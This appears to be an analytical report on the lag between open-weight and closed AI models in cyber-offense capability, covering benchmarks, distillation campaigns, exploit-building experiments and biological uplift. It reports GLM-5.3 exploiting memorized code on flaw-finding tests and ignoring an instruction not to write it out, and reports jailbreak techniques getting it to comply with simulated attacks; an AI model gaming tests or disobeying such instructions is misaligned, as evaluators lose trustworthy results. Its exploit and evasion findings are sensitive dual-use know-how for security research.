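In the latest measurement of the cyber lag, from October 2026, Barry found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by six to seven months. The measurement used an Epoch AI index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. As with general capability, a single benchmark can suggest a different lag. According to the vendor EvoLink, Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54% for GLM-5.3, more than twice that of GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured 41% for GPT-5.5 and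 57% for Mythos Preview, both released in April. GLM-5.3 was out by August, so if the scores are comparable, it overtook GPT-5.5 on this test and nearly matched Mythos Preview within about four months of their release.

### What makes the estimates too high or too low

Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories may hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so comparisons of released models tend to understate how far open models trail closed ones. The understatement matters less for defenders' head start, because an unreleased model helps them only if its developer uses it for defense.

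Closed models can also improve after their first tests. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview, then received a newer one that became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. If the lag is counted from the first version's date, its length depends on which version's scores open models have to match.

Weak testing of open-weight models has the opposite effect. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. A determined attacker would write better instructions, connect the model to hacking tools and perhaps train it further. That would make the real lag shorter than the measured one, unless the closed models had as much room to improve.

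The amount of computing allowed per task can matter more than the lag itself. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, retried its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, and the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate in that data, a doubling every 5.7 months. Most comparisons give open and closed models the same number of tokens. If the comparisons held cost equal instead, the cheaper open models could use more tokens and would probably look closer to the frontier. AISI checked part of this, and its matches on narrow tasks stayed the same when it used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the limit to 50 million tokens.

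Even repeated measurements of the same model differ. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives it 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the joint evaluation two weeks later gives it 24%. A difference of a few points can change which closed model looks like the best match, and so shift the estimated lag by months.

The tests also leave out differences that matter in a real attack. For the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI and AISI switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure the models' full ability. An ordinary customer would face those safeguards, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 helped build exploits without refusing. For an attacker without special access, an open-weight model may therefore already be more useful than a closed one, even if it trails by six months in raw ability.

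"The Last Ones" has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also has a deliberate route to the end, which a real network may not. Every model therefore looks more dangerous than it would against a well-run company. The effect on the lag is harder to guess. A defended network would show a longer lag if avoiding detection takes skills that only the newest models have, but almost no lag if good defenses stopped all the models early.

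Attackers who run models only on home hardware face a longer lag than those who can rent servers. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are large models, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data center chips. Work listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable range for the lag of the best open-weight models of mid-2026, and Barry's later result falls at the upper end. Training to the test and unreleased models could make the true lag longer than this, while better tools and larger budgets could make it shorter, so no single correction to these estimates would give the true figure.

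### Measuring against a moving frontier

How much ability a lag in months represents also depends on how fast closed models are improving. When AISI's figure for the lag fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk. But the difference in ability may have grown even as the lag shortened. GLM-5.2 matched a February model in June, but Mythos Preview had already appeared in April, and AISI describes it as one of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

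A lag measured before a jump in capability can't show how long open models will take to match that jump. AISI made this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber scores, so in July 2026 there was good reason to expect a longer wait. GLM-5.3's reported ExploitBench score suggests that the wait was short on at least that test.

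During a frontier pause, how long open-weight models took to catch up would depend on the remaining gap in ability and how fast their developers could close it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task models can complete, again measured by the time human experts need. Open-weight models trailed by about 4.4 months. Since the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

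The task length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models. If frontier closed models stopped improving and open models kept that pace, open models would catch up in about three months, sooner than the measured lag suggests. Catching up would take about six months at half that pace and more than two and a half years at a tenth of it.

All the measurements come from a period when the frontier kept advancing, so none shows which pace to expect during a pause. The 3.9-month doubling comes from years when open-weight developers had a steady supply of better closed models to study and copy.

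## Whether open-weight models would keep improving if the frontier stopped

Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question for anyone planning a slowdown is how far behind those developers would be if American companies slowed down. They divide the causes of Chinese progress into homegrown ones (chips, researchers and data) and American ones (smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and the help researchers get from American models).

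Most of the sources of open-weight progress would outlast a frontier pause. Smuggled chips would keep working, and anyone could still query the closed models already on sale. But open-weight developers would no longer get stronger closed models to copy, and they would lose many of the new methods that leak out of the leading laboratories.

### Distillation

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on the outputs of its Claude models. By its account, the process works roughly like this:

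1. The copier gets access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so copiers go through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.
2. The copier sends huge numbers of similar prompts, all aimed at one skill, such as coding or using software tools.
3. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the thinking that could have led to a finished answer.
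4. It trains its own model on what it saved. It can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade its own model's attempts, for use in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored trial and error.

A model can learn much more from another model's written reasoning than from its answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on a test of school math problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised its score from 0.8% to 3.4%, while training on the written reasoning of commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On a harder math test, however, the model scored 12% to 16% after training on reasoning and 11% after training on answers alone. The starting score below 1% on the easier test also suggests that the model failed partly because it didn't know how to lay out an answer, so a more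 capable model would probably learn less from the reasoning than that test implies.

Nobody has a good measurement of how much distillation contributes to the best open-weight models. Anthropic says its Chinese rivals' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on it. But Anthropic counted traffic (13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek) and did not measure how much the resulting models improved. At Nathan Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill the reasoning of its own R1 model into smaller ones. MiniMax therefore had plenty of material, but the traffic Anthropic detected from DeepSeek seems too small to explain much of DeepSeek's progress.

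In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computing a developer needs several-fold, but less than tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation and which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so a several-fold saving would narrow that gap without closing it.

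The same saving helps a trailing developer more when the frontier is frozen. If distillation makes training five times cheaper, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' budget has half the money it needs, and the 22-month wait calculated earlier drops to about six and a half months.

Other writers think followers would lose little without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a good start on reasoning but is not the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for big technology companies with their own data. The independents include Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the developers whose models matter most here. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, adds that strong open-weight models now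 serve as teachers themselves, so developers do not need Claude or GPT. During a pause, open-weight developers could keep distilling one another's models.

Open-weight developers can gain only so much by training on the outputs of a model that doesn't improve. When a new Anthropic model came out during MiniMax's campaign to copy Anthropic's models, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. A pause would end these upgrades, although developers could still extract more from the old models and use them to write and grade training tasks.

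The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell copied ability from original work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for this, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale copying, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

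Kimi K3's weakness at exploits fits The Decoder's explanation that Anthropic's filters kept offensive answers out of the copied data. Moonshot could also have given the model little practice at building exploits. If The Decoder is right, open-weight developers who want this skill already have to produce it without copying, so a pause would take away little that helps them develop it.

### Chips and published methods

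In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. That argument applies when both countries keep advancing. If the frontier stopped, matching it would take a fixed amount of computing, while the amount available to followers would presumably keep growing. Ho mentions smuggling and cloud rental as ways to get more, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI hardware to improve substantially by 2030, although export controls limit how far. Passing the frontier would take more chips than matching it, unless methods improved as well.

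Ho thinks followers are unlikely to invent better methods than the leaders. Companies with the most computing power have produced many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, partly because experiments use so much of it. Followers have done better at reproducing advances once they know that something works. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers built reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power for training. During a pause, frontier developers would no longer show followers what works, so followers would have to find out through their own experiments, including the failed ones.

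Open-weight developers could still build on each other's work. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes a model that uses an attention method from DeepSeek to reduce the cost of training and running it, and also presents Z.ai's own reinforcement learning methods. If the frontier stopped, any steady rate of progress would eventually take open-weight developers past it, even if they improved more slowly than the leaders once had.

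### GLM-5.3 and post-training

The best evidence on what followers can add to an existing model comes from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". The published files show that both models have 753 billion parameters, which is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it.

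| Z.ai's reported results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | 29 of 869 tasks | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 | 293 |

CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program by triggering a known flaw. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, points out that this is a poor measure of the ability to find new flaws. ExploitGym and ExploitBench test the further step of building an exploit, which is where the GLM-5.3 model improved most.

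Z.ai achieved this by giving the model more practice, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai trained the model in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, more than its staff could build by hand, so AI agents built many of them. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws but had not aimed for such a large improvement in exploiting them.

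Open-weight models can be trained on scored hacking attempts without a stronger model to learn from. A developer can check automatically whether a program crashed or an exploit gained control, and so can score attempts at attacks that no existing model can carry out. A model trained only to imitate a stronger one has no comparable way to surpass it. Open-weight models' hacking skills are therefore likely to keep improving without new frontier models for longer than skills that are hard to score automatically.

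The evidence that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 is stronger than the evidence for how much. Z.ai's ExploitBench figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are identical to those from the joint British and American evaluation, and the model card describes test conditions only for GLM-5.3. Z.ai therefore seems to have tested GLM-5.3 itself and taken the GLM-5.2 score from the joint evaluation, so part of the 30-point rise could come from differences in setup. Epoch AI's tests rank GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on cyber, which supports a real improvement but can't confirm its size.

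The GLM-5.3 case also doesn't rule out distillation. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, and GLM-5.2 may have absorbed material copied from closed models before the extra practice began. GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can more than double a model's measured exploit ability without a new base model, but not that Z.ai would have done so without closed models to learn from.

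GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well a model can post-train another model, compared with 31.7 for GLM-5.2. Developers with few researchers could increasingly hand some of this work to models they already have.

### Better software and longer runs

Attackers can also improve a model's results without changing its weights. A model that searches for flaws usually runs inside software, often called a harness, that splits the job into steps, runs tools, checks results and has the model try again. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, security engineer Niels Provos argues that much of the ability credited to models like Mythos comes from the harness. Provos used a purpose-built harness with two commercial Claude models and the open-weight GLM-5.1 to reproduce findings from frontier models and discover new flaws.

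Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a less impressive result. The security company asked three leading commercial models and two open-weight ones to find two flaws that Anthropic had described in its Mythos announcement. None succeeded without extremely revealing hints. In one experiment, Semgrep asked each model to examine an entire file, a simpler procedure than Provos's specialized workflow, so the results may not conflict. Semgrep is right that reproducing a published discovery is far easier than making it, but this does not explain the new flaws Provos found.

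Together these tests suggest that a good harness helps a great deal with some flaws but cannot substitute for a stronger model on others. During a pause on training, both attackers and defenders could keep improving their harnesses, and some defenders would share theirs, as Provos did.

Running a model for longer also helps. On ExploitGym, Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks with two hours for each and 70 with six. GLM-5.3 solved 105 with two hours, partly because Z.ai adjusted the time limit for speed. The adjustment was based on speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could generate nearly three times as much text. Kimi K3 could generate about as much in six hours as GLM-5.3 could in two, and with those limits GLM-5.3 leads by 105 tasks to 70. A fair part of an apparent lead in capability can therefore come from speed, which attackers can increase during a pause by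 buying more or better chips.

### The same ability at a lower price

Even if open-weight models stopped improving, using them would probably keep getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

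Earlier estimates of how fast costs fall, collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but less than fivefold a year two years later. During a pause, frontier performance would therefore get cheaper quickly in the early months and more slowly after that.

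The benchmarks behind the 13-fold figure cover math, science and games, so it may not hold for hacking. The figure also comes from a period of constant new releases, and GPT-5.6 Luna was itself a new model. Costs would fall more slowly if a pause stopped developers from training cheaper equivalents of existing models. A pause only on stronger models would still allow that training.

Lower prices increase the number of attacks as well as the number of attackers. Kimi K3 completed an attack on AISI's simulated network in one of every ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who can afford a single attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the price falls 13-fold, the same money buys 13 attempts, and the chance that at least one works rises to about 75%, even though the model is no more capable. This assumes that the attempts are independent and the target doesn't react to the failures. A small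 company can also scan its own systems 13 times as often for the same money, so lower prices don't necessarily favor attackers, but they do increase the risk to anyone who leaves known flaws open.

The hardware a model needs matters because renting servers leaves records with a company that could notice abuse. Epoch AI's 2025 study of consumer hardware (copy on Longterm Wiki) found that models that run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

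That conclusion is probably too strong for hacking. The study used tests of knowledge, reasoning and user preference, and it warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Attacking a network takes a long chain of correct decisions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that models below some size may be incapable of such work however well they are distilled, and that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a hard math competition, while its distilled versions scored 73% with 32 billion parameters and 29% with 1.5 billion.

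An attacker could run a large model at home. According to noze, one program runs GLM-5.2 on a machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed. This is slow, but speed matters less to an attacker who can leave the model running for weeks.

### A ceiling or a mark to pass

Open-weight models seem unlikely to move far past the frozen frontier in general ability, at least during a pause of a year or so. Their developers have less computing power and depend on leading labs to show which ideas work, and training a model to imitate a stronger one does not take it beyond the stronger model's level. GLM-5.3's uneven gains fit this pattern. It matched Kimi K3 overall but answered only 34% of questions correctly on one test of factual knowledge, well below other leading models. More training on coding tasks evidently does not provide everything that a better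 base model would.

Hacking is different because developers can train for it directly. Ho notes that the savings from copying are much larger for narrow skills than for broad ability, and developers can keep training models on scored tasks after the copying ends. Copying has already been partly restricted for exploit building. Anthropic limited access to Mythos from April 2026 and used filters to block advanced offensive requests on its public models, yet Z.ai more than doubled its exploit score by August. This is only a loose comparison to a pause, since Z.ai knew from Mythos what was possible and may have obtained some useful outputs anyway.

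GLM-5.3's results do not show that open-weight developers can lead. It beats the best closed model by less than one point on CyberGym, which tests known flaws, and is still 24 points behind on ExploitBench. But it scored 30 points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2 did two months earlier. At a fifth of that pace, open-weight developers would pass a frontier frozen at 78% in about eight months. Gains are probably harder to make near the top of the scale, and repeated post-training of one base model must eventually yield less. But a pause that binds only the leading developers would not stop Z.ai from training a new base model.

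## Experiments on cyberattack with downloadable models

GLM-5.3's rise on ExploitBench was an improvement at one stage of a cyberattack. An attacker has to find a flaw, trigger it on demand, build an exploit from it, and use the exploit against somebody. Triggering a flaw usually means making the program crash. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) points out that a crash shows only that an attacker can reach the flaw, not that anyone could do harm with it. To build an exploit, the attacker must use the flaw to take control of the program. This often takes several steps, because browsers and operating systems have protections that limit what an attacker can do with a flaw. A sandbox, for example, isolates a web page's code from the rest of the computer.

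The attacker must still choose a target, deliver the exploit, move from the first machine to the valuable ones and avoid detection.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure only how well a model can build an exploit for a flaw it is told about. In ExploitBench, the model receives the vulnerable software and the fix for each Chrome flaw. Automatic checks look for 16 separate abilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. In ExploitGym, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The roughly 900 tasks cover many more programs, including the Linux kernel, and the basic version switches off some of the usual protections.

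On ExploitBench, every model that Cheng and colleagues compared could trigger flaws. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases, while no other model did so with the same software. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos's level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about three months later.

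### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two models for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and concluded that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits on its own. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the study, presents the study's figures alongside those from an assessment that CAISI published 12 days earlier.

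| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | How the tester counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 | Complete exploits only |
| 100 tasks on open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview, 6% | Full control only |
| ExploitBench | CAISI | 61.1% | Best American score, 100% | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | Best American score, 44.4% | Best of three attempts |

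The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be due to chance. A success rate of about 12% is still useful to an attacker, who can rehearse on a private copy of the software and use only the exploit that works. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit about 72% of the time. In practice, the successes probably cluster on the easier flaws, so extra attempts would help less on the hard ones.

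On the 100 open-source tasks, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero, and Anthropic concludes that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. The numbers are too small to show that on their own. With one attempt per task, a model with a true success rate of 1% would score zero on the full set more than a third of the time. ExploitBench gives better evidence of a jump, because Kimi K3 had not reached the top level on any of the same 41 flaws in July.

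CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure. This fits Anthropic's result better than the table suggests. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 nearly matched a model from April, about four months older, while CAISI compared it with the best models available in September, which were more capable.

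ExploitGym and ExploitBench both measure exploit building, but the best American score was nearly five times GLM-5.3's on ExploitGym and only about 1.6 times on ExploitBench. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because ExploitBench gives partial credit for incomplete exploits. But ExploitGym also covers a wider range of software, so GLM-5.3's skill may be less general than its ExploitBench score suggests.

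Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at building exploits, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This finding makes it less likely that the improvement Z.ai reported came mainly from a change in test conditions.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model refuses direct requests to attack a critical system, but simple techniques for getting around the refusals led it to comply with simulated attacks between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but two of the three require a kind of access that Claude's customers do not have. Anyone can try the third on both models, and with it GLM-5.3 complied 64% of the time while Claude refused.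 GLM-5.3 therefore has weaker refusal training, but most of its disadvantage comes from being downloadable, and better training would not remove that part of it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and, as Vonk notes, the study ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. The study also describes GLM-5.3 as lacking meaningful safeguards without mentioning that Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of safety work. During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's interest seems to have affected the framing more than the scores, since tests by CAISI, which does not sell models, also show a large improvement in exploit building. The safeguard figures have less outside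 support.

### From a published fix to a working attack

Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a security fix as soon as Mozilla adds it, often well before users receive it (a delay known as the patch gap). Until recently, working back from a fix to an exploit required specialists and took a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

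In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured for Anthropic how much closed Claude models speed up the development of exploits for N-days, flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched. They switched off the models' safeguards and gave each model one fix at a time, with copies of the software from before and after the fix and no internet access. In the Firefox tests, an exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file that the browser's engine should not be able to reach, and only if it failed on the repaired version.

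| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered, of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws triggered, of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla published the fixes for these flaws a median of 19 days before releasing them to users. The Windows flaws were harder to exploit because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the model had to work from the finished program. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Even with Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's devices.

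Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and turned one that Microsoft had rated unlikely into a full exploit. Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers can do, so defenders who prioritize patches by these ratings may now leave the wrong flaws unpatched.

The set-ups were easier than a real attack in two ways. The Firefox tests used the engine without the rest of the browser and its protections. The Windows exploits raised an ordinary user's privileges to full control, so an attacker would already need access to the machine.

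An experiment at Epoch AI removed the first limitation and used an open-weight model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each new version of Firefox came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor doing more than opening the page. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

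The $1,000 figure is a fair estimate for a repeat attack but much too low for a first one, because it excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, or more than $16,000 for each of the six attacks. This included building a realistic offline copy of the environment and running preliminary tests. An attacker who wanted only one working exploit might need less preparation than a research team, and could reuse the set-up for later versions.

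The six successes are also less independent than they look, because all the attacks on the most recent versions used the same unpublished flaw. The model could not get past Firefox's protections with only a flaw revealed by a published fix, so these attacks combined one with the unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release, and they expect future attacks of this kind to be harder. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker who has one good unpublished flaw can do, but not that GLM-5.3 could break every later version of Firefox.

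Epoch AI counted whole releases when it found GLM-5.3's perfect record against Firefox, while Anthropic counted individual fixes, of which Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18. The results therefore do not show that GLM-5.3 outperforms Mythos Preview, because an attacker needs only one usable fix per release. If a release contained five fixes and a model had Mythos Preview's June success rate of 44% on each, it would have about a 95% chance of exploiting at least one, assuming the chances are independent. Moderate success on single flaws can thus become near certainty against a product with frequent security fixes.

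Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, and suggest that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed. However, Moonshot says it reduced that model's offensive abilities. In one of Anthropic's sessions, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit chain. The run took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Both results can be right, because building an exploit from one chosen flaw is easier than finding a way into each current version. The contrast between the two browsers in Epoch AI's experiment suggests that a product's defenses can matter as much as the attacker's model.

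These experiments weaken the claim that defenders are safe as long as their models are as capable as the attackers'. Defenders had already found and fixed the published flaws that GLM-5.3 used, but users did not have the fixes yet. A stronger model would help Mozilla find more flaws, but each fix published before users received it would point attackers to another flaw. The delay in delivering fixes would remain whether or not frontier development paused, and faster patching would shorten it more than a better model would.

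### Finding flaws and carrying out whole attacks

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs this code supplied an early clue, and in others it supported a finding the model had already made.

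Memory is especially helpful for finding planted flaws, because a model that remembers the original code can notice what someone has changed, whereas a flaw that was there from the start leaves no clean version to compare with. Tests with planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a model would search unfamiliar or private code. Irregular saw the same behavior in closed models, so the problem affects absolute scores more clearly than the lag between open and closed models. In a separate test, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to write out remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so anyway. Cutting off its internet access would not have prevented this, since the code was already in the weights.

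However, GLM-5.3 can also find flaws that nobody has reported. In another Anthropic session, a researcher had it work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. One session is not enough to estimate a success rate, but the model could not have succeeded by remembering a published fix.

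Irregular also tested complete attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. In the successful runs it worked across several machines, wrote and repaired its own tools, and took the target data. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

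Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. The comparison is rough, but it agrees with AISI's tests, in which open-weight models trailed further on simulated networks than on narrow tasks. A downloadable model can evidently come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and still fail at most long attacks. In the three-of-13 result, a scenario also counted as complete if the model succeeded once. An attacker inside a real network may not get another try, because a failed attempt can alert its defenders.

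### What the tests reveal about real attackers

In nearly all these experiments, the model worked alone after experts had chosen the target, built the software around it and prepared a way to check the result. None of the experiments compared people who had the model with people who did not, so none measured uplift. A direct test would give two similar groups of people the same target. One group would use GLM-5.3, and the other would use ordinary hacking tools and older open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download. Researchers would then compare how many people in each group succeeded and how long they took.

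The lack of such a comparison matters most for novices. Ament and colleagues designed their experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers could spend $100,000 on preparation or would know what to prepare. A novice with GLM-5.3 and no help might never reach the 48-hour run. This obstacle could disappear quickly if someone shared a working set-up, because later users would pay only for the run.

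The same tests may understate the danger from skilled attackers, who can redirect a model when it goes down a dead end. The automated tests do not allow this. Xiao and colleagues also kept their Windows software deliberately minimal, and a professional team would have better tools. Anthropic's sessions come closest to this kind of use, and the savings in labor look large, since few people could find and combine several new browser flaws in less than an hour of their own work. But the supervisor was a specialist at an AI company, and a fair measure of uplift would require knowing how long the same specialist takes without the model.

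Xiao and colleagues also give a reason to expect some uplift even without a direct measurement. Building the exploit has historically been the step that depended most on scarce expertise, so attackers should gain a good deal when a model can do it for a few thousand dollars. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers still need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and evade detection. Once exploits are cheap, those steps would limit the number of attacks, which would grow more slowly than the number of exploits.

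Epoch AI's experiment stopped before most of those steps, so nobody had to draw real visitors to the page or use the stolen data before the victim noticed. No provider of the model, including Z.ai, blocked or refused any of the work, so even a monitored service did not prevent it in this case. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favor attackers or defenders overall.

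## Studies of biological uplift from released models

A hacker's model can test an exploit by running it, but there is no test that quick for a biological weapon. An attacker has to get materials and equipment, do skilled work by hand, and often wait days or weeks to learn that a step has failed. A 12% success rate, like GLM-5.3's at building exploits, would be much less useful in a laboratory, where every attempt takes time and supplies.

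However, a single release of a pathogen that spreads between people could kill on a huge scale, whereas most hacking victims eventually restore their systems. Biological defenses also take years to arrive, while browser fixes take weeks. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) describes the first vaccine designed completely with AI to reach a human trial. By June 2026 it had only just passed phase I, the early stage that checks safety and immune response in healthy volunteers.

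### Knowledge tests against experts

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in laboratory work. The questions are meant to have no answers online. Epoch AI reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a closed model from April 2025, outperformed 94% of the virologists.

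Such a score shows that a model has practical knowledge that most specialists can't match on a written test. It doesn't measure whether a beginner could get at that knowledge, because experts write the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

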